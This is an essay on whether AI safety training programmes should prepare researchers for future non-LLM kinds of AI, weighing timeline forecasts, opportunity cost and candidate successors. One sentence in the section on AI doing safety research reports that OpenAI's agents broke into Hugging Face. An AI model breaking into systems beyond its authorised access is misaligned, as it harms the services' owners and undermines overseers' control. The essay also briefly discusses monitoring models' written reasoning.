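# When to train AI safety researchers for future kinds of AI, given short timelines

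## The choice a training programme faces

AI safety training programmes prepare people with a technical or analytical background for research on keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Suppose a programme has 100 places in its next cohort. Its director could have all 100 trainees work on the AI systems that companies run today, or have some of them spend part of their time on systems that nobody has built yet. A different kind of AI may replace today's systems, and the field would then need people who are ready for it. But under the second plan, those trainees would do less research on current systems. The closer very powerful AI is, the less time there is for their preparation to make up for the lost research.

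Many directors face this choice at once. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that help people enter the field, estimated that around 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide counts just over a thousand people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2025. What the programmes teach now will therefore largely determine what the field can do in a year or two.

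### What the trainees would work on

Much AI safety research concerns misalignment, the possibility that a capable AI system will aim at things its makers do not want. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* places the technical work on a spectrum. At one end, researchers write code and run experiments on existing models. They test whether a model can do something dangerous and whether it would, examine its internals to learn why it behaves as it does, or design checks that would prevent harm even if the model were untrustworthy. At the other end, they reason about systems that do not exist yet, often by proving theorems about the properties a safe one would need. Such varied work is hard to add up, so a convenient unit is the researcher-year, which is one year of full-time work by a competent safety researcher.

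The experiments are mostly on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable connection strengths, called weights. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes three broad stages of training. In pre-training, the model acquires its general capabilities by predicting next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and finally adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The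 reward can come from people's judgements or from an automatic check, for instance on the answer to a maths problem.

Much of a safety researcher's skill is specific to the way LLMs are now built. An LLM takes in and produces text, so a researcher can question it, and many models write out intermediate steps that a researcher can read. A finished model's weights don't change until someone trains it again, so a finding about its internals holds until then.

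### Paradigms and timelines

A paradigm is the basic way in which developers build and train the leading AI systems. Today, they pre-train a large language model, then train it further by reinforcement learning. Philosophers of science, following Thomas Kuhn, use the word more broadly, for a whole framework of concepts and standards that makes rival theories hard to compare. *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, a 2018 essay that posed an early version of the director's choice, sets Kuhn's meaning aside and uses the word for the tools and procedures that engineers work with.

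The essay compares AI safety research to work on the hazards of horses in New York. In the 1890s the city had more than a hundred thousand horses, and their manure was a looming threat to public health. When cars replaced horses, some safety problems disappeared, such as manure. Others remained but needed new solutions. People still needed protection from collisions, but airbags and stop lights are nothing like the methods for dealing with a runaway horse. Today's AI safety research could lose its value in either way, and the essay raises the question of whether researchers should diversify across possible paradigms. An analogy cannot show how likely that loss is. This one also leaves out that clearing the streets in 1895 helped the people living there, whatever came later.

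*New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks in the development of current LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design underlying today's models) in 2017, chatbots that learned from human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering in 2024. Any of these could be called a new paradigm, but a training programme needs a threshold based more on researchers' work than on the technology. For this purpose, a new kind of AI is a system different enough from today's that a researcher trained on today's must relearn a substantial part of the job. A system that made no use of language would surely qualify. Step-by-step reasoning probably would not have, since people who had been testing chatbots could carry on in much the same way.

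Harder cases lie in between. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* (x-risk means existential risk) considers how much of today's research would still be useful after such a change, and lists possible successors to LLMs from most to least similar. The most similar is an LLM that gains most of its abilities by updating a bank of memories while its weights stay fixed, and reasonable people could disagree about whether researchers would need retraining to work on it. A less similar successor is an AI that learns to pursue goals before it has a broad understanding of the world.

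A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and a person with short timelines expects it within a few years. Writers choose different levels, which causes confusion. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the full automation of AI research and development, when AI can do all the work of improving AI. It calls timelines short if that happens by the end of 2027, medium if by the end of 2035, and long if by the end of 2045.

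Short timelines bring forward a training programme's deadline, the date after which a trainee's work can no longer affect how the arrival of powerful AI goes. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* gives one reason to expect such a date: once AI can do nearly every job that people now do remotely, it will do the safety research too, and human researchers will have little to add. Training also takes a long time to produce its full benefit because, as *Is the time crunch for AI safety movement building now* explains, organisers have to plan, run and improve a programme, and its graduates then have to get some way into their careers.

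### Two ways to train

Current-systems training is meant to make someone useful as soon as possible in safety work on today's models. The trainee joins a research project early and learns the tools by using them. In MATS's *Summer 2026* programme, for example, 120 fellows worked with mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly on today's models, with a few theory projects.

Hedged training gives up some of that early usefulness to prepare people for a new kind of AI that may not arrive. A general hedge teaches material that would be useful for many new kinds of AI. For example, AFFINE, a month-long, 30-place seminar in the Czech countryside, had its participants study and debate the core difficulties of aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) instead of attempting novel research. Little of that material depends on how an LLM works.

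A specialist hedge prepares people for one specific kind of future AI. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects the decisive systems to learn the way the human brain does, offers a free course on "brain-like" AI, which nobody has invented yet. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes the latest revision. The course assumes no prior knowledge, goes as far as the field's unsolved problems, and officially excludes LLMs.

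In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He counts himself in the small minority who disagree. If his estimate is even roughly right, a programme will train people to work on current systems unless someone makes a case for something else.

A programme can also combine the two. It might have a few of its hundred trainees work on a hedge for the whole period, or have everyone spend a week on it.

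### What the hedge displaces

The economist David Henderson defines the opportunity cost of a resource as the value of its next-best alternative use. In his example, a student's year at a state college costs $12,000 in tuition and subsidy combined. If the student could have earned $20,000 in a job that year, the true cost is $32,000. Room and board do not count, because the student would have to eat and sleep somewhere anyway.

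The hundred-place programme can make the same calculation. Stipends, housing and desks cost about the same whichever training a person receives, so they drop out of the comparison, like the student's room and board. That leaves the near-term safety work on today's systems that a person would have done if they had not trained for future kinds of AI, measured in researcher-years.

The opportunity cost of training researchers for future kinds of AI as a hedge does not appear in a programme's budget, and directors can misjudge it in either direction. Some may think there is none because the accounts look the same with or without the hedge. Others may assume that every trainee assigned to the hedge would otherwise have produced excellent research, when the real alternative was a middling project or one that somebody else would have picked up. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* argues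 that work on LLMs keeps much of its value even if a different kind of AI replaces them, but it expressly leaves opportunity cost aside, so its argument cannot settle where the next trainee should go.

### Four ways it can turn out

The result depends on whether the programme hedged and whether a new kind of AI arrives before the deadline. If it arrives later, the result for these trainees' work is the same as if it had never arrived.

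| | The programme hedged | The programme did not hedge |
|---|---|---|
| **A new kind of AI arrives before the deadline** | The programme gives up some near-term output. If the hedge taught the right things, its trainees are at work on the new systems while others are still learning about them. | The programme gets all of its near-term output. Its trainees then have to retool, and their work on the new systems starts late. |
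| **No new kind arrives before the deadline** | The trainees are ready for a system that never comes. The programme has given up near-term output and has only some general skills to show for it. | The trainees work from the start on the systems that turn out to matter. The programme loses nothing. |

The case against hedging comes from the bottom row. If a trainee spends the programme on the design of brain-like AI and the powerful systems turn out to be LLMs, the trainee will have permanently lost the chance to run experiments on them.

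Some writers doubt that such a loss would be total. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people can hand unfinished research to capable AI systems, which may then continue it instead of relying more on their own judgement about what to study. This is a fair point about research, but it helps less with training, because a trainee who has read and argued for a month without writing anything has nothing to hand over. AFFINE's organisers predict in their retrospective, *AFFINE*, that as AI gets better at well-specified problems, the bottleneck will be people who can work out what the problem is. If so, a general hedge would have some value even in a world of LLMs. Participants rated the seminar highly, but their ratings are not evidence for this forecast.

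In the top row, graduates of the programme that did not hedge keep some share of their usefulness when they move to the new systems (their transfer). They make up the rest over their retooling time, the period a researcher trained on today's systems needs to become fully productive on a new kind. The programme loses only part of the work they would have done during that period, and the hedged trainee's advantage is a head start of the same length.

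But a programme in the top left-hand cell may have prepared people for the wrong new kind of AI. If it trained specialists in brain-like AI and the new kind is an LLM with an elaborate memory, it has given up the near-term output and its trainees must retrain anyway.

Short timelines weaken the case for preparing for a new kind of AI, because they leave fewer years in which a head start could help. They also make it more likely that no new kind appears (the bottom row), since there is less time for that to happen. Forethought expects superintelligence that comes soon to be especially likely to come from the current paradigm. But a programme with short timelines may still have reason to hedge. If a new kind did appear with little time left, retraining could use up all of it, and only the few people who had already prepared would be able to do much about it.

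### The estimates the decision needs

Weighing these outcomes takes six estimates, made in order because most depend on an earlier one. The first is the deadline, because the chance that a new kind of AI arrives depends on the date chosen. The second is the chance that one arrives before that date. The third is the match, the chance that what a hedge taught fits the new kind of AI, which matters only if one arrives.

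The fourth estimate is training time, which uses up part of the period before the deadline whichever option the programme chooses. The fifth is the near-term output lost to the hedge, which depends on how much of the training the hedge takes up and how good the displaced work would have been. The sixth is retooling time, which together with transfer limits how large a head start can be. It can also override the other five estimates. If researchers could retool overnight, a hedge would be a waste even if the director were certain that the paradigm was about to change. A break-even formula combines all six estimates to give the probability of a new kind of AI above which the hedge is worth more than the work it displaces.

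## How long training has to pay off

To judge from a forecast of AI progress whether a trainee's work will come in time, a director has to decide which event would make the work useless, find a forecast of that event, and estimate the chance that it won't have happened by the time the work starts to matter. The first step is easy to skip because people often quote forecasters' dates without saying how the forecasters defined the event.

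### Which event ends a trainee's usefulness

The period in which training can pay off might end when AI becomes able to take over or transform the world. By then, people will have either made that AI safe or failed to, so a newly trained researcher can add little. Alternatively, the period might end when AI does safety research better than the trainee does. People could still influence the outcome at that stage, but the trainee would no longer be much help.

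AI may well overtake human researchers before it is able to transform the world. A company with AI that can do research would probably use it to build better AI, and AI able to transform the world would follow. Researchers will be overtaken at different times, mediocre ones before excellent ones.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 roundup of forecasts, lists half a dozen events that people mean when they talk about timelines. One is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change how things turn out. This is almost exactly the deadline that a training programme faces. The best-known forecasts instead date AI abilities, which are easier to define, so readers have to guess how much time separates each ability from the point of no return.

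### Current forecasts

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The group uses three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

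The group's dates have moved in both directions. At the end of December 2025 it pushed them back, and its model then put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast for the Automated Coder earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, moved his median date, the date by which he gives it even odds of arriving, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

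Forecast timelines shortened sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Their main reason was a report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it at length. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no significant bottleneck in the next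 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

This was strong evidence against the group's earlier model. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. But outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. The update forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027 by extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions, in late 2027 by extrapolating the automation of Anthropic's research tasks, and in mid-2028 by extrapolating workers' own estimates of their productivity gains. The agreement among these methods is less impressive than it seems, because they all assume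 that a recent trend will continue, and much of the recent data comes from one company.

Mowshowitz thinks the update went in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even people who fear an AI takeover generally agree that such extreme risks are probably a few years away rather than months.

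Other forecasters spread their estimates much more widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and that most of them give wide ranges themselves. Scott Alexander's forecast in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) is similarly wide. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

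| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
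| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047, assuming it comes this century |

The gap between 2027 and 2050 makes the disagreement look larger than it is. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good at only one occupation, while the panel's AI has to excel at all of them. The panel's date therefore depends on the occupation that takes AI longest to master, and a panellist could expect AI to take over AI research 15 years earlier without contradiction. The panel also answered before METR's report came out.

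Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, because companies have to adopt it and regulators have to allow it. AI can be dangerous before it replaces most workers, so someone who took mass unemployment as the deadline for training safety researchers could be a decade late.

Some of the disagreement is real, though. TED-AI is a harder milestone than Alexander's, yet the AI Futures Project's lowest probability for it before 2028 is higher than the 25% Alexander gives his own by 2027.

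Of these events, Ord's is the closest to the first deadline for a training programme, because it includes the ability to take over. One reader objected that it was too vague to forecast and that its parts could come at very different times. Ord accepted that but saw no precise substitute. A more precise measure, such as the date when AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, would need a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline for finishing safety work. People would also argue about the last 1% of jobs, which hardly matters to the risk.

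### The chance of finishing in time

Ord shows what a broad forecast means for a slow project with the example of a book. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting the planning, the book deal, the writing, publication and a year or more for readers to respond. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The book then comes too late in one case out of five, and keeps 80% of the value it would have had with unlimited time. In general,

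value kept = 1 − F(t),

where t is the time from the start of the project until it has its effect, and F(t) is the chance that the deadline falls within that time.

The table below repeats the calculation for training. One column uses Ord's forecast. The next uses the forecast Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026, when Ord wrote the essay, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave a 10% chance within a year, a median of 2030 and a 63% chance by the end of the next US presidential term. The last column uses the AI Futures Project's November range for TED-AI, essentially the same milestone, and counts from early December 2026. The table spreads the chance evenly between the dates the forecasters gave.

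| Time from start to effect | Ord's broad forecast | Kokotajlo's forecast, early 2026 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 99% | 98% | 85–92% |
| One year | 97% | 90% | 40–68% |
| Five years | 80% | about 45% | at most 35–65% |

The bottom right-hand figure is an upper limit because it leaves out the chance that TED-AI arrives after 2027 but within the five years.

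Training that pays off in three months keeps most of its value under every forecast. A one-year programme also keeps almost all of its value under Ord's forecast, but it loses between a third and three-fifths under the November forecast. Most of that difference appeared during 2026, since a one-year programme still kept 90% of its value under Kokotajlo's own figures that spring.

To choose a row, a director should count the time until a trainee's work affects how someone builds or controls AI, not just the length of the course. Ord similarly counts the time until a book affects its readers. If the graduates of a three-month programme need another nine months to find a position and produce a result that an AI company can use, the programme belongs in the one-year row.

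The formula also makes long training look better than it is. It treats training like a book, which only has to come out before the deadline, but a researcher keeps working from the end of training until the deadline. If the deadline is two years away, someone who trains for three months has 21 months left to work and someone who trains for a year has 12, yet the formula counts both as in time. If the deadline is 12 years away, roughly Ord's median, they have 141 and 132 months. The nine extra months of training reduce working time by 43% in the first case and 6% in the second.

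A director who can't decide between the forecasts can combine them. Ord suggests that a mixture of several experts' distributions would be a reasonable forecast. If Ord's forecast and the middle of the November range (a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028) are given equal weight, training that takes three months to have an effect keeps about 94% of its value. It keeps about 75% if the effect takes one year and at most 65% if it takes five.

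Planning for the single most likely date is much worse than planning for a range of possible dates, weighted by probability. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution gave a 28% chance of such AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. A plan built only for the next term would leave out 65% of the probability. Mowshowitz, whose timelines are far shorter than Ord's, similarly says that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

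### The case for slow projects

Ord thinks that people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as training promising students, completing a PhD or founding a research field. If a five-year project has a 1 in 5 chance of being too late, it has to be 1.25 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.8) as one that pays off at once to be an equally good choice. A person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so a 20% loss will often leave the ranking unchanged. Ord guesses that when the option that would be best ignoring timelines takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for them.

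Ord's main example of a large payoff is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. Ord and William MacAskill launched it in 2009, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. A training programme could grow similarly if its graduates trained others. But Ord chose a project that succeeded, and it took 17 years to reach that size. A project that starts now would have five fewer years if transformative AI arrived at Ord's median date.

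The required advantage rises as timelines shorten. A five-year project would have to be about 2.2 times as valuable as an immediate one under Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, and at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as valuable under the November forecast. An exceptional project could still be that valuable. Ord also favours immediate work on the grounds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so an extra researcher is worth more today. In some areas this neglect matters more than the risk of being too late.

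Commenters on the essay mostly accepted the uncertainty but disagreed about what to do about it. One, who gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, argued that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. This commenter reasoned that a near future is easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that AI is more dangerous if it comes soon, so good work could prevent more harm. The commenter also expected work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AI came late, and work aimed at long timelines to adapt less well if AI came early.

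That last claim matters most for training because, if it is right, current-systems training is the safer choice even for someone with a broad forecast, since its graduates can adjust later. But the reader offered it as an expectation, without data. It is also least likely to hold if a long timeline brings a new kind of AI. Ord points out that neither LLMs nor transformers existed nine years ago, and recommends less enthusiasm for approaches tailored to today's world if transformative AI is that far off. A longer timeline leaves more time for slow training to produce results, but the technology is also more likely to change in the meantime.

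Another reader doubted that the field had prepared well for short timelines. This reader thought too many people work on solving alignment, which is unlikely to succeed if AI comes soon, and too few work on delaying AI. The objection applies to both current-systems training and hedged training, because neither would delay AI.

### When AI does the safety research

The strategy for university groups depends on the second deadline, when AI does the safety research and there is no longer any point in training new people for it. One commenter guessed that about half of new entrants will always lag behind frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Trainees and AI are both improving, and a trainee who starts behind and improves more slowly never catches up. For that trainee, the deadline has passed before training begins, whatever happens in the rest of the world.

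METR's time horizons are one way to test that guess. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by 55–70% during a programme of 10 to 12 weeks and tenfold in a year. A MATS fellow's project takes 400 to 480 hours of full-time work, a length the horizon would reach early in 2028 at the same rate.

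But a research project is rarely like a METR task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that the people who set the human times are skilled professionals with little or no prior knowledge of the project. A safety researcher often has to work out what the task is and may have no way to check the answer. So even if the trend holds, early 2028 is an optimistic date for AI that can do a fellow's project.

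METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing evaluations is a large part of safety research, so the first result suggests that in November 2026 a trainee with good ideas for evaluations could still contribute something that the models could not.

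Records of work inside AI companies also show lower abilities than METR's headline figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. By this measure, agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, roughly a tenth as long as METR's figure of 27 hours.

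In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites such data as evidence that the best-known forecasts greatly exaggerate AI's ability to do real research, and argues that the gap is growing. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at a stricter standard of 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

The gap may arise partly because the two organisations measure different people's time. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need, which is longer than someone already familiar with the project would take. OpenAI's estimates presumably reflect how long its own staff would take. A trainee is a newcomer, so METR's hours may be the fairer comparison for the first months of a job, although OpenAI's tasks are closer to the actual work. Even by OpenAI's slower figures, agents doubled their success rate in seven months on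 tasks that might take a junior researcher an afternoon.

Anthropic's figures rise faster still. In a September 2026 post, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and six months of data is a short record for projecting sixteen months ahead. People at Anthropic also told METR's investigators that AI sped up research mainly by assisting humans, and less by working fully autonomously.

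*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. People who expect human researchers to stay useful often point to this ability. AI models and 24 recruited experts worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Few trainees will have better taste than the best of 24 experts, so on problems of this type the commenter's guess of one half looks too low.

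Still, *TasteVal* gave the models their problems, and METR's failed evaluation designs suggest that models are worse at seeing that a problem matters than at choosing the right experiment for it. Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, from the same month, rightly claims only that AIs are good at the type of research taste that people can measure.

A trainee whom AI outperforms can still be useful if the trainee and the AI together do better than the AI alone. The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't cover whether adding a person would help the AI team, since it only compares AI researchers working without people to the best people working without AI. But it sets the bar at the world's best researchers, and AI will pass an ordinary trainee well before that. A trainee's deadline could therefore be later or earlier than the forecast of 2027.

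While AI still needs people, better models may make each person more productive. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task with a clear measure of success. But if the effect is common in safety research, a year of a researcher's work will produce considerably more in 2027 than it did in 2025, so spending that year in training will mean giving up more research.

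OpenAI's staffing suggests that AI has not yet replaced people in safety work and that human researchers can still contribute. The documented human effort that OpenAI spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as new hires and existing researchers moved into the area. Growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so the increase was partly a response to the break-in. The increase also doesn't show that the company wanted beginners.

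The commenter's guess is therefore plausible for some work but unsupported for the rest. Someone who mainly runs experiments that others have specified could have little to add by late 2027 or 2028. If they start a three-month programme in January 2027, they may have only nine months of useful work left afterwards. Someone who can find neglected problems, design a convincing test or judge whether an AI's safety research is sound may remain useful until the first deadline, so a director can use the broader forecasts for them.

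## How likely a new kind of AI is before the deadline

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether large language models can lead all the way to superintelligence. A training programme can plan without settling that dispute, but it needs to estimate how likely a new kind of AI is to arrive before the deadline, and how likely the programme is to identify it in advance. A director could be certain that something will eventually replace LLMs and still have no reason to hedge, because the replacement might arrive after AI has taken over safety research or might be something that nobody taught.

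Training specialists as a hedge is useful only if a new kind of AI arrives before the deadline and it is the kind they studied. If a director sees a 30% chance that a new kind arrives in time, and a 20% chance that it would be the one the trainees studied, the hedge has a 6% chance of being useful.

### Candidates to succeed today's models

Today's LLMs stop learning when their training ends, so one candidate for a new kind of AI is a system that learns during use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares an LLM to the hero of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. An LLM can consult notes too, but developers can change what it knows only by retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material. A system that learned during use would keep changing after developers tested it. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that such an AI might fail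 to understand something during a test and work it out later.

Another candidate is a model that reasons in a form people can't read. Current reasoning models write out their steps in words, but a later model could pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next, which can carry more information than words. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, proposes that companies agree on a limit to AI's capabilities and not cross it until they reach some safety milestone, such as a successor to the tools that monitor models' written reasoning.

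A symbolic hybrid would combine a neural network with a program that applies explicit rules to symbols, as algebra software does, and would get much of its ability from that program.

LLMs acquire broad knowledge from text before anyone trains them to pursue goals. A different system could acquire agency, the capacity to pursue goals over many steps, before it knew much about the world. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch by playing them, did something similar in the very small world of each game.

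Brain-like AI, the subject of Byrnes's course, would learn mainly by reinforcement and planning, as Byrnes thinks people do, instead of by imitating text.

AI systems might also design their own successor. An LLM might, for example, teach the successor law by directly adjusting its weights and components, whereas developers today would train it on legal textbooks. This possibility leaves the successor's design unspecified, so no course could teach the details.

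The candidates overlap, since brain-like AI would also learn during use, reason without readable text and acquire goals early. Some candidates are much closer to today's models than others. An LLM with a better memory could appear soon, but nobody knows how to build brain-like AI.

### What has changed in the models so far

Reasoning models are the best argument that the change has already happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted curves to four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence in three of them that progress had sped up since 2023. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit those three best. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

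But the underlying models had hardly changed. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI's November post gives it for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from later stages of training and from step-by-step reasoning, so AI can become far more capable without becoming a new kind of AI.

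OpenAI still describes its method as pre-training a model and then drawing out its abilities, though it says new algorithms can blur the line between the two stages. By this description, the company's strongest models at the end of 2026 belong to the same paradigm as the first ChatGPT.

### Byrnes's case for a brain-like successor

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (February 2026), Byrnes told podcast host Liron that LLMs get their abilities mainly from imitation. They are trained on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data, and when a new situation resembles something in that data, they do what a person did next. Byrnes thinks this produces impressive abilities quickly but makes it hard for LLMs to go far beyond what people already know.

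People don't seem to have that limit. Byrnes's example in *Foom & Doom 1* is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having grown up around a grammatical language. An LLM that had never seen a grammatical language would not invent one. So the brain must learn in some other way, which Byrnes thinks is fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and people invented both farming and rockets with the same brain design. If evolution found such an algorithm, researchers may find it too.

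The next steps are more speculative. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI could learn to think at a human level on a single gaming graphics card. He also thinks that once such a system did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0–30 person-years of further research, and the whole transition would take zero to two years. In June 2025, he wrote that he usually says the new paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, and he doubted that anyone would get there in under five.

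He also thinks hardly anyone is preparing. He once opened the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, at a random time and had to scroll through 20 posts to find one that didn't assume LLMs would lead to superintelligence.

The brain is good evidence that a different kind of learning algorithm can work, but not that LLMs will fail, and developments since 2025 have counted against Byrnes on the second point. He told Liron that he had been wrong to say LLMs would plateau, since even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He now says only that LLMs will never match a brain in some respects. He also conceded that the latest LLMs can do more than he would have predicted if forced to guess. But he still expected them to struggle more the further a task was from anything people had done before.

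Nine months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Byrnes had used the hypothesis in *Foom & Doom 1* to show that an idea can go undiscovered for years despite a large prize. The proof is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs struggle with anything new, because no person had found one for the model to imitate. However, a mathematician can check a proof, and Byrnes's test for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) has no such check. The test requires an AI to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help.

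### Why others expect LLMs to get there first

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a very different paradigm is possible but doubts that it would arrive so suddenly. The commenter expects developers to have a weak version before a strong one, and they could combine the weak version with LLMs. Someone would also use a much bigger computer cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter adds that chess and Go programs took many years to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of champions. Even if the decisive system is very different from an LLM, the commenter thinks it is less than 50% likely to be brain-like.

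Another reader, commenting on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, objects that his picture of LLMs is out of date. Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training, so each year imitation may explain less of their behavior. If that is right, AIs could acquire much of what Byrnes expects from a successor to LLMs while still being LLMs.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the leading AI companies have no economic reason to risk switching to a new paradigm, because LLMs still improve with scale. In the past, a new paradigm became useful when more computing power stopped improving the old one's results. If scaling stopped working, the companies would spend a few months trying existing proposals and continue with whichever worked.

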